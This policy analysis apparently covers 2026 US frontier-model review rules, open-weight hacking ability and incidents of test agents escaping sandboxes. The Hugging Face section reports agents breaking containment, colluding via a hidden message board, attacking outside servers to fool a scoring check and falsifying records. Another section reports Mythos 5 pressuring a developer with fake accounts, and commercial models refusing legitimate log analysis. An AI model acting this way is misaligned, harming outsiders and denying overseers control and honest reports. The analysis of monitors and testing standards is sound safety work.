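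The NSA's role raises another problem because the agency helps defend American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, and it could use a model that finds zero-days for either purpose. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but leaves the details to the framework. The company therefore has no public assurance that officials would report flaws they found during the review to the people who could fix them.

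### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

The government asked OpenAI to limit a model's release before the framework was ready. On 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to Stratfor, the company complied because it saw this as the best way to reach wider access, but it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". On 8 July, the administration gave "the green light" for a broad launch, Axios reported.

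Conner (2026) calls the government's scheme a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and makes the full case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that the secret framework, the action against Anthropic and the delay to GPT-5.6 together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, but Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to define that power and let courts review its use.

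In a licensing system, a company needs permission, an authority can refuse it, and the company faces a penalty for going ahead anyway. The GPT-5.6 case fits the permission requirement well, since OpenAI wanted to release the model to everyone, waited 12 days and went ahead once officials agreed.

The evidence that officials would refuse a release outright is weaker. They delayed GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic withdraw two models for less than three weeks, but they did not permanently block any of the three. A regulator that eventually approves every model can still have a lot of influence, because even a few weeks' delay puts a developer at a disadvantage when competitors release new models every few months.

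The order has no penalty for developers who don't take part, but they may still face pressure to do so. Kessler testified in July that his bureau had ways to limit the spread of models that companies had not shown it. Conner argues that the directive against Anthropic, issued two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, served as an implicit threat. This is weaker evidence of pressure, because officials issued the directive over a jailbreak, not because Anthropic had skipped a review.

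Companies may also join out of self-interest, which Just Security observes is often why industries accept voluntary rules. A developer that passes the review could advertise this to banks and hospitals, and one that takes part can influence rules its rivals have never seen. OpenAI's public reluctance suggests that self-interest was not its main reason in June.

So Conner's description is largely right for the few companies that make the most advanced closed models, at least for June and July. It fits other developers less well, since the framework excludes open models and, according to Axios' sources, will probably leave out many companies whose models are less advanced. Outsiders cannot tell how the system has worked since August because the government has not published which models it reviewed, how long the reviews took or what it decided.

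The scheme is called voluntary, but it may leave developers worse off than a formal licence would, because a licence would let them read the criteria and challenge a refusal in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* made a similar complaint in June, calling the action against Anthropic the worst kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. Several bills now before Congress would give testing a legal basis.

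### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark's tasks secret. If a developer knew them, it could train its model to fail or refuse them while leaving the underlying ability intact, so a dangerous model would fall below the threshold. The tasks might also reveal which techniques the NSA considers most effective, and attackers could use them to improve their own models.

This benefit may be smaller than it appears. The White House's fact sheet describes the benchmark as something "against which industry may assess their models", and the order lets officials share results with developers. The large companies with covered models have the most to gain from cheating on the tests and are also the most likely to learn how they work. Outside researchers who might notice the cheating would probably learn much less about them.

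The government could also publish the rules while keeping the tasks secret. De Mooy points out that export controls have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key length or processor speed at which a company needed a licence, but kept its methods of assessment classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, such as breaking into a simulated network without help, without revealing the network. It could also publish when the 30 days start and how to appeal, since knowing this would not help anyone cheat on a test.

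Keeping the framework secret mostly harms those outside the process. Stan argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules, and reports that groups from both left and right want them published. A small developer may be exempt, but it has no public text to confirm this. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that allied governments do not know whether they can qualify as trusted partners, which matters because some lost access to Mythos in June.

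Outsiders also cannot check whether the tests are good. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Britain's AISI had published its results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so anyone could compare the two. If the NSA sets its threshold too high or uses outdated tests, outsiders probably won't notice until a dangerous model is public.

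Semafor published a more relaxed view, that the government is hiding little because it has not yet worked out how to test these models. This is plausible, given how vague the leaked definitions are. But it weakens the case for secrecy, since an unfinished method would benefit from outside criticism and publishing it would reveal fewer secrets.

### Whether 30 days is enough

Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests. AISI needed only hours or days to jailbreak Fable 5, and government testers with enough staff and computing power could repeat an exercise like AISI's simulated network attack many times in a month.

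Testers would have more trouble with a model that beats all the existing tests, as Mythos Preview did with AISI's longest single tasks, because harder tests take time to write and check. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to find some risks. If testers find a serious flaw in a model that is almost ready for release, the developer also has little time left to fix it.

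The 90 days in the rejected draft would have helped with this, but longer testing has limits too. Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, despite the earlier testing. Millions of users will try things that a small team does not. A longer review also keeps the model from defenders for longer, and Stratfor warns that such restrictions could help Chinese competitors.

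Thirty days is much too short for patching. PHP's maintainers needed twice that long. Between May and November, open-source maintainers patched the flaws Anthropic reported at a rate of about 100 every 30 days. At that rate, they would fix about 300 in 90 days and would need almost four years to clear November's backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

Most defenders could not use the 30 days for patching, because the government gets the model before the other trusted partners do. Officials could use Gold Eagle to pass on the flaws they find, but the order does not require this. Companies like Mozilla would have to wait for the partner stage to start. The order sets no minimum length for that stage, so a developer could release the model to the public one day after giving it to its partners.

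## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during a test, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. They escaped an environment that was meant to keep them off the internet, then searched Hugging Face's systems for ways to cheat. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused much of the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. By September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AISI had also disclosed that models had reached real systems during tests.

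### How the models got out

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws that Anthropic had earlier used to test Mythos Preview. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

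The agents had no direct internet connection. Their only outside access was through a server running a product called Artifactory, which let them install software packages. On 8 July some of them used a zero-day in Artifactory to reach the internet. They also found a way to leave each other messages on the server, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

Two days later an agent found working login tokens for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The agents combined the tokens with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers and went from the first server to administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories, some private data, and credentials for systems including the company's internal messaging. They also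 copied some of the private data into public datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models, datasets or software packages. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) says the company recorded about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said the agents had only simulated the destructive commands they sent to its cloud systems.

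### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through monitoring that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and had cut the agents off by 13 July. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told the police. The company could have reacted sooner. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, reports that the system did not rate the alerts as urgent enough during the attack.

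When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal network prompted an investigation, and a day later the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

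It had missed several earlier chances to stop the agents:

- In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet during training.
- On 27 June an alert showed agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took the server offline and fixed the flaw they knew about, and testing resumed two days later.

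OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the July alert did not understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on this test. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

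The incident led to some repairs. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) points to release notes for Artifactory that credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. Other companies that use Artifactory therefore got patches for flaws that OpenAI's models had found, in some cases by exploiting them.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The research model did most of this activity, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%.

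Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

OpenAI first said the models broke in to steal the answers. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to generate correct answers without doing the tasks, within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scoring software would also check how they got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first evening and passed.

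Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." But of the agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied contained false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications METR found were small trials, meant to deceive the scoring software rather than people. They still matter for regulation because an auditor would rely on the same transcripts.

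The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and could not question the research model. OpenAI chose the dates they examined, a period that Fortune (2026) notes was narrow. It could also remove non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

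### Why a rule about releases would not have applied

OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so the 30-day government review in the June executive order would never have started. Officials approved the broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July, the day the agents reached the internet.

A review of the released product would also have missed much of the danger. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. The test left out those instructions and software, along with the classifiers. To measure a dangerous ability, a developer has to run the model in its least protected form, often thousands of times and on tasks that reward breaking in.

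The break-in was foreseeable, at least in outline. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmarks had already shown that frontier models could carry out such an attack. AISI had also described a model that attacked the test infrastructure after it was accidentally given an impossible challenge.

Stopping the tests would be worse, because developers would have to guess which safeguards a model needs. A better rule would apply as soon as a developer runs a capable model with tools, whether in training or testing. A rule limited to formal tests would not have covered the events of May, which happened in training. OpenAI has adopted a broader rule for its own work, which requires monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that involves tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the work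 unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### The logs that commercial models would not read

To find out what the intruders had done, Hugging Face gave AI agents the full log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. GLM helped it reconstruct the timeline and list the stolen credentials in hours instead of days.

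The refusals are another case where the purpose of a request isn't clear from its text. A criminal who wanted to reuse someone else's exploit could paste in the same commands as an investigator and ask what each part does, and the classifier has no way to determine which of them owns the hacked servers. Under Anthropic's categories for Fable 5, log analysis is benign and should be allowed, but these logs were full of working attack code, which resembles material Anthropic blocks. Anthropic had also made Fable's classifier stricter about two weeks earlier to get the US export controls lifted.

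Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that defenders need open models because "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform. Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security.

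Delangue's business depends on open models, and Sacks claims more than the evidence supports. The same incident shows what capable models may do when their safeguards are off. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. The refusals hindered its investigation, but there is no sign that they let the intruders get further. Hugging Face also had the hardware and staff to switch models quickly, which a small hospital would lack.

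### Other models that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations, and the company found a fourth in August. An outside firm, Irregular, had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake.

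In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

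AISI had a similar problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

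| Who ran the test | How the model reached outside systems | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It broke out through an unknown flaw | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | It used a connection left open by mistake | Anthropic, in a later review |
| AISI | It used internet access that AISI had deliberately allowed | AISI |

Meta and Google have also confirmed intrusions by their models, as covered in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely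 unacceptable".

In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI tests, models with reduced safeguards harmed outsiders while pursuing the task they had been given. The main difference is that hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated and experimented with falsifying their records, while each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved a single copy of Claude, and none tried to hide what it had done.

Anthropic at first blamed the test setup more than the model. It withdrew that explanation in September after finding that Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they can tell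 they are being tested. In the second case, the improvement may not carry over to real systems.

### Standards for testing

In August Anthropic asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, which could serve as a first draft of a legal standard:

- Keep tests off the internet by default, and check this before each one.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision.
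- Confirm that every task has a solution.
- Tell the model what it may and may not touch. This should be an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim that it has no access.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves its scope.

The standard needs live monitoring as well as a check of the connection. That check would have prevented Anthropic's own four incidents, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which found a previously unknown flaw. Monitoring only the model's reasoning is not enough. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

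Requiring solvable tasks would hinder testing the most. Testers often struggle to tell whether a flaw can be exploited, and a task that no model or person has solved is a good way to find out whether a new model outperforms all earlier models and people. A less restrictive rule would let testers keep such tasks if the model has an approved way to give up. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible.

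A standard would slow testing down. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models while it drew up these practices, and OpenAI paused some training and shut down ExploitGym. The delay seems justified when the alternative is breaking into other people's servers. The rules should also cover governments. AISI used to routinely allow internet access, and the NSA will test the most capable models under the executive order.

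### Reporting deadlines

A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an intrusion would have changed little in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it connected the intrusion to its models. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations three days later. The two it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything and learned of the incidents only from Anthropic.

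The Medicare breach is a better argument for a reporting deadline, because the Australian government did not hear about it until September, three months afterwards. A legal duty to report would have got the warning to Australia sooner if OpenAI knew about the breach earlier. Otherwise, only better monitoring would have helped.

Requiring reports of near misses would be more useful. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a server in its own network. If it had been required to report this, a regulator could have asked why the tests were restarting on 7 July. The requirement would need a high threshold, such as a model gaining administrator access or an unauthorised internet connection, or officials would receive too many reports of minor cheating on tests.

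The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason for regulation but would not have required OpenAI to report it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the breach, so the gap may be an oversight, and removing the exception would be simple.

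### Emergency access for victims

OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme only after the attack. Victims who apply during an attack may get an answer too late. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days, but OpenAI's agents needed far less time to spread through several of Hugging Face's clusters.

Developers could offer victims a faster route to help, but attackers would pretend to be victims. To limit the damage, such a service could accept logs and return a timeline, a list of stolen credentials and signs of the intruder to look for elsewhere, but refuse to write or improve exploits. Anthropic already restricts its code-scanning service for businesses in a similar way.

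A model for incident response would not have to be very powerful. GLM 5.2 was good enough to analyze Hugging Face's logs, and Epoch AI cites estimates that put its hacking ability between that of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, well below Mythos. A developer could therefore loosen the safeguards on an older model for incident response, and someone posing as a defender would gain little beyond what they could already download.

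Hugging Face advises organisations to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model that runs on their own computers. This avoids refusals and keeps stolen credentials inside the organisation. A security firm or national response team could keep such a model ready for organisations without the hardware or staff, provided victims can reach them at weekends, when much of this attack took place.

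## Open-weight models and the limits of restriction

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model worse at hacking, but Britain's AI Security Institute found it about as good at attacking simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in June. Restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from attackers only until an open model catches up, which has recently taken about four to seven months.

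### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of how well a model can exploit real software flaws. The scores come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

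The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and by its own count it succeeded, because DeepSeek's model scored higher than the filtered version. But that also lets an attacker who wants the missing skill download DeepSeek's model instead.

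Filtering training data can remove texts that teach particular techniques, such as ways to escape a browser's sandbox. But exploits also depend on the ability to read code, reason about memory and debug programs, and removing that ability would ruin the model for programmers. Mythos Preview became good at hacking without any explicit training for it.

Moonshot also started filtering late in the model's development. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. K3 had already learned from its original text and code, so the filtering probably affected only the later training.

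Further training can restore a skill that filtering has weakened, but this takes more work than undoing a refusal. Developers often train a model to refuse requests it could fulfil, and anyone with the weights can usually reverse that easily. Restoring a filtered skill means teaching it to the model, which would require hacking exercises, software to score them and enough computing power to train a model with nearly three trillion parameters. A state agency could manage this, and a criminal group could retrain a smaller model. The improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro shows how much post-training can add.

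Attackers may not need to get around restrictions if an open-weight model is already capable enough. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks. These had basic defences such as real-time antivirus, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. K3.1 Pro took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, which is too small a difference to show that either model is better. K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once, and neither model completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

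The filtering hurts defenders, who also need to write exploits. A company that runs K3.1 Pro on its own servers gets a model that is worse at writing them. General programming ability seems to have suffered little. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, though a comparison with the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro would be better evidence.

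On 14 August another Chinese developer, Z.ai, warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Once the weights are released, users can remove many of those safeguards.

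### How far behind open models are

AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The table also includes later estimates, one of them for general ability.

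| What the comparison measures | Open model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI: simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI: index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months, as of October |
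| AISI: new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 5 months |
| Raschka: general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 64 days |

These estimates are rough. AISI has more short tasks than networks, so it considers the tasks better evidence. It probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did little to get their best performance. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some models' scores on Epoch's index rest on only a few tests. Epoch's lag would also be nearly two months shorter if it were counted from the open model's release, as AISI's is, instead of back from October.

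The date of measurement matters because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind on 3 December. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind that day.

Raschka's index covers general ability, and open models seem to trail further in hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general ability at its release in July. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models on both of its tests:

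- In AISI's older simulated attack, K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.
- On ExploitBench, K3 did not reach the top level on any of the 41 flaws. The American models did so on 20 on average.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This would make sense if K3 had learned from closed models whose classifiers blocked most answers about hacking, but China's commerce ministry denies that Moonshot built K3 by distilling American models. In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The gap did not last, and by November K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos Preview's successor on AISI's new networks.

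### How much time a restriction can buy

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If AISI's comparison is right, withholding Mythos gave defenders at most about seven months before attackers could download a similar model.

Whether that is enough depends on how quickly they patch. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in a widely used open-source library, and an open model that can find the same flaw is released 150 days later. A browser and a hospital's patient monitor both contain the library. The dates below are invented, except that the monitor's library takes 60 days to patch after the report, about as long as PHP's maintainers needed.

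| Step | Browser | Patient monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Someone confirms and reports the flaw | Day 10 | Day 30 |
| A patch is ready | Day 24 | Day 90 |
| The product's maker sends out an update | Day 31 | Day 150 |
| The user installs it | Day 45 | Day 210 |

The browser's users are safe with 105 days to spare. The hospital is exposed for 60 days after the open model appears. With a lag of four months, the hospital would be exposed for 90 days, and with seven it would finish just in time. If the manufacturer had to wait two months for access to the restricted model before starting work, the wait would use up 60 of the 150 days.

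This calculation is too optimistic about the hospital, because the patch itself shows attackers where the flaw is. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this on Firefox, whose source code is public. GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had appeared in the code but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Anthropic considers Firefox close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates automatically.

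Hospital equipment is much further from the best case, because restrictions give defenders time to find flaws and write patches but much less extra time to install them. Attackers could study the library's patch from day 90 with a weaker model than the one that found the flaw. The hospital would then be exposed for up to 120 days, no matter how long the restricted model stayed ahead.

### Saxe's argument against restriction

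On 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned to the public, the security researcher Joshua Saxe called for spreading these abilities faster. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that restriction makes people less safe because defenders can gain more from AI than attackers can. He wants hosted models to be widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and American companies to publish stronger open models.

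Saxe's argument starts from the premise that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more of the chips that run AI. This is true overall, but the resources are in the wrong places. Google cannot use its spare chips to install an update at a small hospital, and the open-source maintainers who fell behind on Anthropic's reports had a greater shortage of people than of models.

His next premise, that defenders control the software and can check it before release, is stronger. An attacker cannot stop Mozilla from scanning the next version of Firefox, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that way. Wider access would help other companies do the same with new code, but it would do less for organisations that run someone else's old software, and nothing for a device whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

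Saxe also thinks defenders have more reason than attackers to adopt AI, because defenders are already losing and a skilled team can break into almost any organisation without AI. Penetration testers would probably agree about the skilled teams, but such teams are scarce, so attackers still have a lot to gain from cheap AI. Defenders' motivation is also doubtful, since some critical infrastructure organisations turned down help from a finalist in DARPA's contest.

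The evidence on monitoring is mixed. Saxe expects attackers to avoid hosted models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them. Many have used hosted models anyway, including the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic could see what they were doing and ban them, which partly supports Saxe, but in the 2025 campaign it did so only after some break-ins had succeeded. Nobody knows what share of attackers use hosted models, because those who run open models on their own computers leave no record with a developer.

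Saxe's observation that "the sky is not falling" was fair in July, and most attacks since have used familiar methods. But he wrote it four months before anyone could download a model at the level of Mythos 5, so the lack of a crisis up to then is weak evidence of what will happen now.

He is probably right that no country can stop these abilities from spreading, and his estimate that open models are only a few months behind agrees with AISI's. But a delay can still be useful. In the example above, five months was long enough to protect every browser user.

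Saxe's two recommendations are also in tension, because monitoring is his main safeguard for hosted models and nobody can monitor an open one. He accepts that open American models would help some attackers, but worries more about companies letting Chinese models run commands on their servers. He imagines democracies relying on models under Beijing's indirect control for 80% of their AI use. He gives no example of such a model sabotaging a server, so his claim that this risk is much greater than the risk of misuse is a judgement. Still, an open American model weaker than the best Chinese one would give companies an alternative while adding little to what attackers already have. Ergo may be such a model, though Raschka's ranking doesn't measure its hacking skill.

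### The case against publishing the weights

Those who want to restrict open release stress that it is permanent. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could switch the model off and add a new classifier. If someone found a worse problem in K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could fix its own hosted version but not the copies people had already downloaded. AISI points out that publishing a model's weights means permanently giving up the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model.

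The risk from open-weight models would matter less if everyone patched quickly. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the risk-assessment group SaferAI, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

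Low prices strengthen his argument. In AISI's July tests, a full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much worse at the attack, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus, an approach that suits poorly defended targets.

If one American company withholds its weights, attackers can still use a similar model from China. Papadatos's rule would work only if every leading developer followed it. The case for withholding weights is strong when a developer's model is far ahead of the open ones, because publishing them would immediately end the defenders' head start. The case is weaker when the model would only match what people can already download.

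### What governments can do about foreign models

Governments have little direct power over a model that a foreign company publishes. US export rules exempt published software, and Moonshot exports nothing from the US when it posts files in China. SecureWorld's *Alert* concludes that the American export control strategy currently cannot reach such models. Controls on chips may slow the development of future models, but in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, some banned chips are getting past those controls.

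The US testing framework does not help here either. It reportedly excludes open models so far, and because it is voluntary, Moonshot would have little reason to submit its models to the NSA even if the rules allowed it. Excluding American open models is harder to defend, because a review before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

A government could ban the use of foreign open models within its borders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". Because criminals would keep their copies, a ban would mainly affect people who obey it, such as the Hugging Face staff who used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

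Rules for companies that host open models look more promising. Few criminals own computers that can run a model as large as K3.1 Pro, so many would have to rent the hardware. Governments could require hosts to verify their customers' identities and look for signs of attacks. Attackers could still rent abroad or use a smaller model, but they would lose some of the convenience and skill that make the largest models attractive.

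Governments can also test foreign models before their weights are published. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. AISI and CAISI published their results on the 23rd, so defenders had a few days' warning. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 12 days after the model became available through the service, but AISI's results came more than a month after the weights. Faster testing or a longer gap between the two releases would give defenders more warning. Chinese developers might agree to a longer gap, since Z.ai delayed its weights and Moonshot filtered its training data without any American law requiring it. Saxe doubts that the US and China could cooperate on stopping the spread of these abilities, but a few extra weeks before publication would be a much smaller request.

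### Countries outside the access programmes

Many countries have few organisations in the American access programmes, so open models may be the best they can get. Siddharth Yadav, a fellow at the think tank ORF Middle East, argues that most should build their national cyber defence on open models. If criminals attacked a hospital in Nairobi or a payments system in Jakarta, he writes, the defenders would have to use whatever tools were publicly available. He recommends that governments fund their own open models and share the work of testing them for safety.

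Yadav somewhat overstates the exclusion, since OpenAI has promised Daybreak Blue to any verified government body, though Blue barely helps with advanced requests.

Open models also protect a country from a cutoff like the one in June, because neither Washington nor Beijing can withdraw weights already on a government's own computers. But the computers are harder to obtain, and a poorer country may have to rent them from a foreign cloud company, which could cut it off or see its data. The country would also depend on Chinese developers to keep publishing new models.

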